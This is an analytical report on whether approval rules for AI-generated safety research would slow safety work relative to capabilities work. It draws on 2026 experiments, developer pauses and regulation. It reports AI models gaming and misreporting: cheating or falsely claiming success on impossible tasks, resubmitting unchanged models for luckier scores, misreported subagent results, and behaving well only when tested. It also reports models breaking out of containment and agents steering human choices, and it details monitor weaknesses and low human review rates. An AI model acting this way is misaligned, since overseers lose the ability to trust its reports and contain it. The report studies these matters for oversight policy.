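So far, correct and wrong results have counted equally. But review is meant to stop wrong results, and a team that publishes many of them may make less progress than a slower team that publishes few.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 percent of safety results are right without review and 95 percent with it. Over 48 weeks at the tenfold speed-up, a team without review completes 60 results, on average 36 right and 24 wrong. A team with review completes 10, on average 9.5 right and 0.5 wrong. If wrong results did no harm, the team without review would be almost four times as productive.

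Suppose each accepted error cancels *c* right results, because other researchers waste time building on it or have to repeat work. The ungated team's net progress is then 36 − 24*c*, and the gated team's is 9.5 − 0.5*c*. The two are equal when *c* is about 1.13. If each error cancels two right results, the gated team has a net gain of 8.5 and the ungated team has a net loss of 12.

This threshold is not very high. The ungated team produces 0.75 right results a week, so an error that wastes a week and a half of its time is enough to reach it. The threshold would rise slightly, to about 1.3 right results, if the panel rejected most of the wrong results without correcting them, because the gated team would then produce fewer results in the same time.

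The break-even point rises as agents become faster, but it never passes 1.5. Without any speed-up, the gated team comes out ahead even if errors do no harm, because it produces 3.8 right results in 48 weeks against 3.6 for the ungated team. At a value of 1.5, the ungated team's 24 errors cancel all 36 of its right results, so working faster would not increase its net output.

The comparison depends much more on how often unreviewed results are right. If 90 percent of them were right, the ungated team would have 54 right results and 6 wrong ones, and each wrong result would have to cancel about eight right ones for review to be worth the delay. At 75 percent, the figure is about 2.4. Anyone defending or attacking an approval rule on these grounds needs to know the agents' error rate, and the choice between 60 and 90 percent here is arbitrary.

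A poor panel can also appear useful in this calculation. If review caught nothing, the gated team would have six right results and four wrong ones. It would still do better than the ungated team if each error cancelled more than 1.5 right results, but only because it did less research when research was doing net harm. A regulator that saw fewer bad results after introducing a gate would therefore need to check whether the panel was finding errors or merely reducing output.

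A retrospective audit reduces the harm each error does. If auditors usually found errors within a few days, few researchers would have built on them, and *c* might stay below 1, in which case the ungated team would keep its speed. But weighing errors against correct results doesn't work for a mistaken assurance that leads a developer to deploy a dangerous model, because no number of correct findings would make up for a catastrophe.

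### The gap that exists without a gate

Safety research may fall behind capabilities research even if neither needs approval. A forecast from January 2026 predicted that AI would speed up progress tenfold in most areas of capabilities research before it did so in most areas of safety research. The forecaster scored five areas of each kind on how easily AI could speed them up, using seven factors such as how long the tasks are, how good the feedback is, and whether progress depends more on labour or on computing power. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 out of 10 and safety research 5.21.

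Scores for individual areas of safety and capabilities research overlap a lot, even though the averages differ. Alignment theory scored lowest at 4.04, mainly because it depends on insight and its results are hard to verify. But tests for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, and *AI control*, the study of how to safely get useful work from models that may be trying to cause harm, scored 5.78. Both scored higher than improvements to pre-training, which scored 5.37 because they need so much computing power. The highest scores, above 7, went to making training more efficient and building the software that lets a model act as an agent.

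The forecast is a set of judgements, and its author called the model highly uncertain. He spent about a week on it, combining his own ratings with those of several AI chatbots, and the result depends on how much weight each factor gets. One critic thought he had underrated a problem for capabilities research. As models become able to do tasks that take weeks, testing whether a new model is better will also take weeks, so capabilities researchers will lose some of their quick feedback. Many safety experiments could still use tasks that take minutes or hours.

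Lermen reaches a similar conclusion to the forecast and adds a difficulty specific to safety research. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test, so a good score needs further checking. When Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Mythos Preview, they found internal signs of this awareness in 29 percent of transcripts, but the model mentioned it in only about 1 percent. This is less of a problem for capabilities research, since a model can't fake high performance on a hard problem.

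If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, an approval requirement would widen the gap. Suppose agents make capabilities research ten times as fast but safety research only twice as fast. Without a review, a capabilities result takes 0.8 weeks and a safety result takes 4, a ratio of 5. With a four-week review, the safety result takes 8 weeks and the ratio becomes 10. The review doubles the ratio here, whereas it multiplied the ratio by six when both kinds of research sped up tenfold. The effect is smaller because the review is a smaller share of the total time when safety research is slow. But safety research is then further behind overall and has less time to spare before it is needed.

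### When the delay claim holds

The claim that review slows safety research relative to capabilities research is strongest when fast agents do the safety research serially and the review panel's capacity does not grow with the number of submissions. It also requires that capabilities research not face similar waits. Under those conditions, even a modest review becomes the main limit on the pace of safety work. In the first example, to keep the slowdown below 10 percent at the tenfold speed-up, the panel would have to decide every submission within about thirteen hours, or hold no more than one result in fifty for a four-week decision.

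The claim that review slows safety research relative to capabilities research is weak when most safety studies can continue during review, or when the whole field already spends most of its time waiting for computing power and people. It fails if the rule delays capabilities research equally. It can also fail when only safety research needs approval, provided that unreviewed results are often wrong, the errors cause serious setbacks and the review panel catches them. A team subject to review would then complete fewer studies but still extend the safety range faster than a team without review.

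## What experiments with AI researchers show about speed, errors and review

Whether review is worth the delay depends on how fast AI agents work, how often their results are wrong and how many errors reviewers catch. Experiments published in 2026 measure speed fairly well for narrow tasks, but they give only rough figures for cheating and false reports, and very little evidence on how many errors reviewers would catch.

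### A week of human work and 800 agent-hours

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study of *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who must one day supervise AI smarter than themselves. The researchers scored each training method by the *performance gap recovered*. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if trained on correct answers.

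Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each given a different vague suggestion about where to start, then worked on the problem for five days. They shared findings on a forum, and a server scored each idea. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap after 800 combined hours, and the work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

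The comparison favours the agents because two people working eight-hour days for a week put in only about 112 hours. The problem also suited the agents unusually well. Anthropic chose it because a single number measures success, and concedes that most alignment problems are messier.

The methods carried over unevenly to other tasks. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human result. Their second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they saw no statistically significant improvement. They had tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so the result may be weak evidence about the approach as a whole. But they also warn that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

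If this result had needed four weeks of outside review before anyone could use it, the project would have taken 33 days instead of five. A panel reading the write-up would probably not have predicted the failure on Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers found by trying the method. They recommend letting agents test their ideas on several datasets during the project, which would catch some of the same failures without a panel.

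The study also gives a reason to worry about requiring approval for individual experiments. When the researchers made the agents follow a fixed sequence, from proposal to plan to code, the agents made much less progress. Without that sequence, they ran small tests of an idea before running larger ones. Requiring approval for each experiment would prevent those small tests.

### Approval by software

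*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* extended the approach to ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. The top-scoring method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen for all ten failures. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

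For comparison, the researchers recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and gave each up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

These figures overstate the agents' advantage. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored attempts per failure. Because the scores are noisy, the highest of 150 is partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that kept the model's general abilities intact scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours. The researchers don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they suggest that people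 should choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find.

A further test was closer to real development. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of building training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. With the best one, the model scored 65 percent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. The score is probably inflated, because Sonnet 5 had optimised for that same audit, which covered only the ten failures. But a developer could plausibly use such a result in its next model, and a two-month review would take about 24 times as long as the research.

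The same experiment includes an automated approval step. Before training a model, an agent writes its short paper without results, and the system freezes the text so that the agent cannot rewrite its reasoning to fit the outcome. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data, copies a frontier model's answers or uses a larger model to generate training data. Another monitor compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the paper omits a detail needed to reproduce the work. Any edit to the code cancels the approval, and the evaluator will not score an unapproved method.

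This approval step cannot have taken much time. Five agents worked for 48 hours each, or 240 agent-hours in total, and produced about 150 scored methods, so each method took at most about 1.6 hours on average. Training took about half an hour of that. The agent also had to search the literature, write the paper and the code, and wait for its scores, so approval took less than about an hour on average and probably only minutes. In the earlier example with a tenfold speed-up, where a safety result takes 0.8 weeks of work, an extra hour would lengthen the work by less than 1 percent.

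A human reviewer who spent an hour on each of 150 methods would need almost four working weeks to review two days of agent work. At $150 an hour, the review would cost $22,500, while the agents' model usage would cost at most $960.

The monitors work quickly because they check rules with fairly clear answers. They do not check whether the benchmarks reflect how a model behaves in real use. They also run on the same model as the agents they check, so they are less independent than the outside reviewer an approval requirement is supposed to involve.

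A check with clear rules can still miss something important. The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but with only 200 to 300 test questions for each, it could miss drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The reported methods all passed, although they lowered the instruction-following score on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any single drop could be chance, but if the ten results were independent, chance alone would lower all ten only about once in a thousand times. Because the evaluator checked one method at a time, it could not detect this pattern, but a person comparing the ten results could.

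The researchers also checked for cheating after each run, using a monitor that read the agents' full records, including their reasoning. They excluded 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 percent). In most of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which the approval step had no rule against. None of the 39 is among the study's reported methods. In this case, auditing afterward caught misconduct that prior approval could not, without making any agent wait. But the 2.4 percent counts only the cheating that the monitor detected, and leaves out honest mistakes.

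### Cheating when the task is impossible

Agents cheat more when they cannot succeed honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of attempts by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29 percent of samples.

Neither figure measures how often ordinary research results are wrong, because ordinary tasks usually have an honest solution. But current methods may not be able to solve some alignment problems, and an agent told to deliver a solution anyway is in a similar position to one given an impossible task. Justifying an approval rule by error rates would therefore require a separate rate for each kind of research, because a rate from benchmarked work would probably be too low for open problems and a rate from impossible tasks would be too high for most other work.

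### Open-ended questions

Many research questions have no benchmark for an agent to optimise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers.

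They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including debugging the rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was poor. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped those ideas within ten hours and wrote up negative results. In the tabular-data paper, the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

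Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to a lenient outside AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. The reviewer's performance suggests that software might one day screen open-ended research before approval, though both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

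Two papers are too few to estimate precisely how often agents fail. Both were rejected, but the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 16 percent to 100 percent (95 percent confidence interval). The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A rerun of the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model in different software, produced similar failures.

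A paper can be rejected without reporting false results. The team found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments in the finished papers. Subagents misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught all five. The papers failed mainly because the experiments were weak and the conclusions went beyond the evidence. A developer that read either paper carefully would have had little reason to use it, so an outside panel would have added protection mainly if the developer read carelessly or wanted to believe the result.

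Experts needed days to grade each paper, so the researchers studied only two. A panel would need days of scarce expert time to judge six days of agent work, and a developer can run many agents at once.

Quicker review is less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. A panel that reviewed safety research in the same way would reject some sound results and approve some bad ones largely by chance. The 95 percent accuracy assumed in the earlier calculation therefore looks optimistic for such a panel.

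### What reviewers do when output doubles

The best long-run evidence on overloaded reviewers comes from software. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

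Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, and that the number without a written human comment roughly quadrupled.

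After the company set its target, pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. The labelled pull requests may have been more complicated, so AI authorship may not fully explain the difference.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps much of the lost human review was unnecessary, or the automated reviewers caught enough. He and colleagues caution that counting reversals misses some defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also cannot attribute the whole doubling to AI, because developers chose when to start using it. Their preferred estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46-fold, and it comes from a company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. This uncertainty matters less for the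 question of review, because reviewers' load doubled whatever the cause.

The company coped by letting more changes through without human review. Safety researchers who needed an outsider's approval could not skip review, so they would have to wait in the queue unless the panel began to approve submissions with less scrutiny. At the company, the median reviewer gave about twice as many approvals without a written comment as before, though reviewers may still have read those changes carefully.

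Public AI projects show a similar strain. Bodkin and colleagues analysed code from 224 organisations and compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. People still reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no detectable AI involvement, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code on those changes fell to 46 percent of the early 2024 rate. On changes with signs of AI use, they fell to 36 percent of that rate. The share of changes that people reviewed fell below 30 percent for accounts that submit in bulk with automated tools.

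Comments per line is an imperfect measure of reviewers' attention, because it falls when people submit more code and reviewers write the same number of comments. By mid-2026 the median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code, so a constant number of comments would have cut the rate to about 35 percent of its old level. The figures are therefore consistent with reviewers working about as hard as before, or slightly harder, on nearly three times as much code.

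*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that some maintainers of open-source projects did not explicitly review most of the pull requests that people wrote with AI help before closing them. These pull requests passed faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. AI-written work may therefore be reviewed more slowly in some places and hardly at all in others.

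None of these software studies separates safety work from capabilities work. They show that human review does not grow as fast as AI output, which would affect both kinds of research. Requiring approval only for safety research would turn this shortage of review into a formal delay for safety work.

### An experiment with and without a gate

No published experiment appears to have compared safety research under an approval requirement with the same research without one. The AAR experiment could be adapted to do so, since its code is public. Researchers would randomly assign teams of agents to the same alignment failures, with the same deadline and one of four rules:

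| Condition | What happens to a method before other agents may build on it |
|---|---|
| Software only | The existing monitors approve it |
| Panel | The monitors and a panel of people approve it |
| Sham review | It waits as long as the panel would take, then passes automatically |
| Audit | It passes at once, and people check a random sample afterwards |

The sham review separates the effect of waiting from the effect of the panel's judgement. Comparing the panel teams with the sham-review teams would show whether the panel's judgement helped, and comparing the software-only teams with the sham-review teams would show how much the delay hurt performance.

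Researchers would also plant a known number of faulty methods, such as ones trained on leaked test data, and count how many the panel and the auditors caught. They would judge the final methods on benchmarks that neither the agents nor the reviewers had seen, and record how many agent-hours went into building on methods that later failed. Other teams would work to raise a model's coding scores without review. Researchers could then measure the gap between safety and capabilities progress under each rule, and repeat the experiment with waits for approval of a few hours, a day and a week.

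The safety teams would run each condition five times on each of the ten failures, because a single run can succeed by luck. These 200 runs would use at most about $192,000 of model time, excluding the cost of chips. Asking people to spend an hour on every method in the 50 panel runs would cost over $1.1 million. Limiting the panel to the ten methods per run most in demand among other agents would reduce that to $75,000 and would resemble a rule that requires approval only when someone relies on a result.

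Such an experiment would cover only failures that already have benchmarks. Studying open-ended research would require experts to grade the papers, as in the NeurIPS test. Even at two days a paper, comparing 50 papers produced under an approval requirement with 50 produced without one would take 200 days of expert work.

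## Which research AI developers and governments hold up today

Capabilities results often had to wait for approval in 2026, although the earlier calculations assumed they never do. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their own capabilities research, sometimes for weeks, and OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for much of its everyday research. Most of the evidence comes from the two companies' own posts, so it may be biased in their favor, and it covers no other developer.

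### What the two companies stopped

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately stopped jobs on research computers in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and let each job resume only after checking it. It also paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

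A second stop followed on 20 September, when a model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November policy paper. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively.

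Anthropic's first long stop came in April, when it froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. An environment is a task with some way of scoring the model's attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on every environment that the automated checks flagged, and flaws piled up faster than staff could fix them. The company flagged more than 10 percent of its production environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and every repaired environment had to be certified again before being used in another training run.

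In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It paused outside groups' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of these environments were running again by the end of August, but some were still waiting for a person to review them.

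On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the longest delay, which did not follow an incident. The company would postpone pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale internal research continues during the delay. Dozens of engineers who had worked on expanding model capabilities have moved to safety, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

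| What the company held up | How long | Kind of research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | About a month from April | Capabilities |
| OpenAI: jobs in which advanced models run code or use internet tools | Varied by job, from July | Both |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Capabilities |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Capabilities |
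| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | Safety |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, some longer | Capabilities |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days from September | Both |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks from November | Capabilities |

The capabilities and safety labels are approximate, because reinforcement learning also makes models more honest and obedient, and pausing it delays that too. But most of these holds mainly affected capabilities research. The one that affected only safety research, the pause in cyber evaluations, was also among the less disruptive. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, it was relatively minor, and the pause in training environments was plausibly a lot more expensive.

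### Whether safety teams were exempt

OpenAI gave safety work priority in August but did not exempt it. A significant number of jobs involving Astra, its newest model at the time, had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment jobs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that smaller-scale training and evaluations, other research and product work continued. The broader September halt covered evaluation as well as training, so tests of how dangerous a model is stopped along with the work that makes it more capable.

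Safety research can also be more dangerous to run than capabilities research. In a cyber evaluation, evaluators may switch off a model's safeguards and instruct it to break into a target, and they repeat this many thousands of times. Anthropic notes that these tests reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, which makes them unusually likely to end in an incident.

After its three incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept new conditions. By default, tests should run in a sealed environment without internet access. Before starting, evaluators should have the model, under close human supervision, search that environment for weaknesses and try to escape. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. A monitor should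 watch the model throughout and end any run that goes out of bounds.

All of this adds work before an outside evaluator can measure anything. The conditions seem reasonable, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too. But they suggest how safety research could end up with the heavier burden even without a rule that singles it out. If a regulator required approval for dangerous experiments, whatever their purpose, many safety tests would need it, but a new method for training a model on ordinary programming tasks would not.

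### An approval requirement for ordinary experiments

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that tracks jobs on its research computers and can stop them. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job gets an identification number when a researcher starts it. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If a monitoring system stops the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job loses access to the models.

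Every research job that uses a model as an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case. This covers training experiments, evaluations and data processing, so it applies to both safety and capabilities research. It is the closest thing in either company's account to an approval requirement for everyday experiments.

The requirement is also recent. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but said that making this documentation as rigorous as it is in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Six weeks later, OpenAI was requiring an approved case for ordinary research jobs, so some of those cases probably fall well short of that standard. Approval adds almost no delay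 per experiment if one case covers a thousand similar experiments, but if every new experiment needs its own case, the wait could resemble the four-week review in the earlier example.

The safety case for a job is also meant to show only that the job is safe to run, for example because the agent cannot reach the internet. An outside review panel would have to judge whether the results are correct, and a perfectly contained experiment can still produce a false result. If an agent wrongly concluded that a training method had made a model honest, Control Room would have no reason to intervene.

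Monitoring is a smaller, steadier burden on both kinds of research. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. A safety team with a fixed budget can therefore run about a sixth fewer of these evaluations. A capabilities team loses a similar share of its experiments, though OpenAI says the amount varies a lot between jobs.

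### How little people review

People look at very little of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's disclosures that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its internal coding agents' sessions reached human safety reviewers. They also estimate a rate for Anthropic from published figures. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of them, or at most one in a million. The Anthropic estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

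These figures cover checks for misbehaviour and leave out the times colleagues read each other's code or discuss each other's experiments, so they do not show that only one research result in a million gets human scrutiny.

The reviewers also check work after it is done, so their queue does not normally delay research. The hundred-week backlog mentioned earlier, from a surge of 5,000 flags, is unlikely in normal conditions. Anthropic's monitors already raise twenty times that many flags in an ordinary week, and software filters out nearly all of them before a person looks. A backlog would build up only if the filters passed all 5,000 to reviewers, as they might in a serious incident. Pistillo and colleagues concede that reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency. The danger they describe is that misaligned agents keep working while the flags wait, not that research stops until someone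 approves it.

OpenAI's September incident shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

Before the summer, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished, and it now says that its security work had overlooked evaluations. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its models and on frontier training runs. Safety tests may therefore have had less oversight than some capabilities work did. Both companies have since extended live monitoring to evaluations. Safety work may now draw more flags relative to its size, because some of it deliberately provokes the behaviour that monitors look for. Neither company's figures separate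 safety research from capabilities research, so they don't show whether this is happening.

Requiring people to judge every AI-generated safety result would take far more human attention than either company now gives its agents. Even if only one in 100,000 transcripts at Anthropic contained a safety result worth submitting, the panel would receive 500 to 1,000 submissions a week, ten to twenty times the number of transcripts that people there review now.

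### What governments require

No government appears to have ordered any of the pauses in the table. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, it "voluntarily informed the administration", according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have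 adopted similar rules, and New York's take effect in January 2027. None of these rules require developers to get research results approved.

In September 2026, California also passed SB 813, a law on independent organisations that would verify developers' safety practices. This moves the state from disclosure towards audits, but auditing a company's practices is different from deciding whether it may use a finding.

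The European Union also regulates models rather than research results. Developers that have signed its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models have committed to giving the EU's AI Office a report on each model's safety and security, but they do not need the office's approval to release the model. Once a model is released, the AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict or withdraw it if it poses a serious risk.

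The rules also apply mostly to finished models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, covers models it has released to the public. In some cases it also covers models used only inside the company, where the risk is that a model could get around human oversight. The rules don't apply to an agent's discovery, whether about honesty or coding, until it contributes to a model they cover. Pistillo and colleagues complain that existing law largely fails to require developers to disclose how much research they have handed over to agents.

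OpenAI and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. In November it gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. METR will run two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that Apollo Research will place a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. He considers this good work by credible partners, but short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. These assessments are audits because OpenAI's research continues while they take place.

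One possible exception would delay only safety research. According to an unconfirmed report, the US government has asked developers to let it test new models before the UK AI Security Institute sees them. If the report is right and the American tests took a month, the institute would lose a month of evaluation while the developer kept improving the model. The American tests are also safety research, so the request would change which government learns about a danger first more than it would reduce the total amount of testing. The loss would be greater if the institute then had too little time before the model's release to find problems the Americans had missed.

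### Large runs and everyday results

At these two companies, capabilities research is already reviewed when it involves the largest training runs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI placed Astra at that level in September because of its hacking ability. An internal group advises on which safeguards are enough, and the company's leaders accept or reject the advice under the oversight of a board committee. This resembles a reliance gate on capabilities research, although the people who give final approval also run the company.

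Developers can easily relax checks they impose on themselves. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. Its current policy sets public goals for safety that the company describes as "no hard commitments", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Nine months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic delayed its next model, though it could have chosen not to.

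Approval by people may also be less independent than it looks. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents to favour one option. People working with those agents chose it 86 percent of the time. An executive who approves a training run on the basis of an agent's summary could be steered in the same way.

Pauses and approval requirements also affect speed very differently. Suppose a six-week pause stopped all of a developer's capabilities research once a year. In the earlier example with a tenfold speed-up, the capabilities team would complete about 58 results that year instead of 65, while the safety team under four-week review would complete 11. The review has a larger effect because it delays every result. This comparison understates the effect of postponing a flagship model, since much later work builds on it, but overstates the effect on everyday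 research, which continued during Anthropic's delay.

The premise is mostly right for those everyday results. A developer can use an agent's new coding method as soon as its own staff are satisfied with the test scores. The main exception on record is Anthropic's certification of training environments, which checks their quality before anyone uses them in capabilities research. That check ran into problems that a safety panel would probably face too. Submissions outpaced the reviewers, so the company stopped accepting changes for a month. Some reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

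Everyday safety results, like everyday capabilities results, need no outside approval today. An alignment team can adopt an honesty method developed by an AI agent just as a capabilities team can adopt a coding method, and at OpenAI both teams need an approved safety case before running experiments. Requiring approval only for AI-generated safety research would therefore introduce a difference in treatment. How much this slowed the safety team relative to the capabilities team would depend on whether a large run had to wait for the results that needed approval.

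## Whether developers would publish informally or withhold findings

No AI developer has yet faced an approval rule that covers only AI-generated safety research, so predictions about disclosure start from what a developer gains or loses by publishing. Economists studied a similar problem in the 1980s, whether a seller who knows about a flaw in a product will tell buyers.

### When silence counts as bad news

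Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers from 1981, showed that buyers can sometimes work out what a silent seller is hiding. Suppose ten developers run the same honesty test on their models and get scores from 1 to 10, with 10 the best. Readers know that all ten ran the test, and nobody can fake a score. If every developer stays silent, readers assume the average, 5.5, so the developers that scored 6 or more gain by publishing. Readers then assume that the remaining five average 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish too. By the same reasoning, the developer with 3 publishes next, and then the developer with 2. Only the developer that scored 1 stays silent, so readers can infer its score.

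Economists call this *unravelling*, and it depends on readers knowing that the test took place. AI agents can run hundreds of tests that nobody outside the company hears about, so a developer that hides a bad score can look the same as one that never ran the test.

An approval requirement gives developers a second innocent explanation for silence, which is that their results are under review. Suppose that of 100 research teams, 20 never ran a test, 60 got a good result and 20 got a bad one. If the good results are published at once, 40 teams are silent, and half of them are withholding a bad result. If a review panel holds the good results for four weeks, all 100 teams are silent during that time and only 20 have a bad result, so readers have much less reason to be suspicious. The panel could mostly prevent this by publishing a list of the submissions it has received, without their contents.

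### Rules that make ignorance attractive

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite (1985) added the seller's decision whether to test. If sellers obey a law requiring them to disclose every test result, a silent seller has no results, and buyers can't hold his silence against him. He may then prefer not to test. Without such a law, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding something, so he tests in order to have a result to show. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2012) found a similar trade-off for product risks. Compulsory disclosure gives the public more of the information firms already have, but firms have more reason to look for risks if they may withhold bad news.

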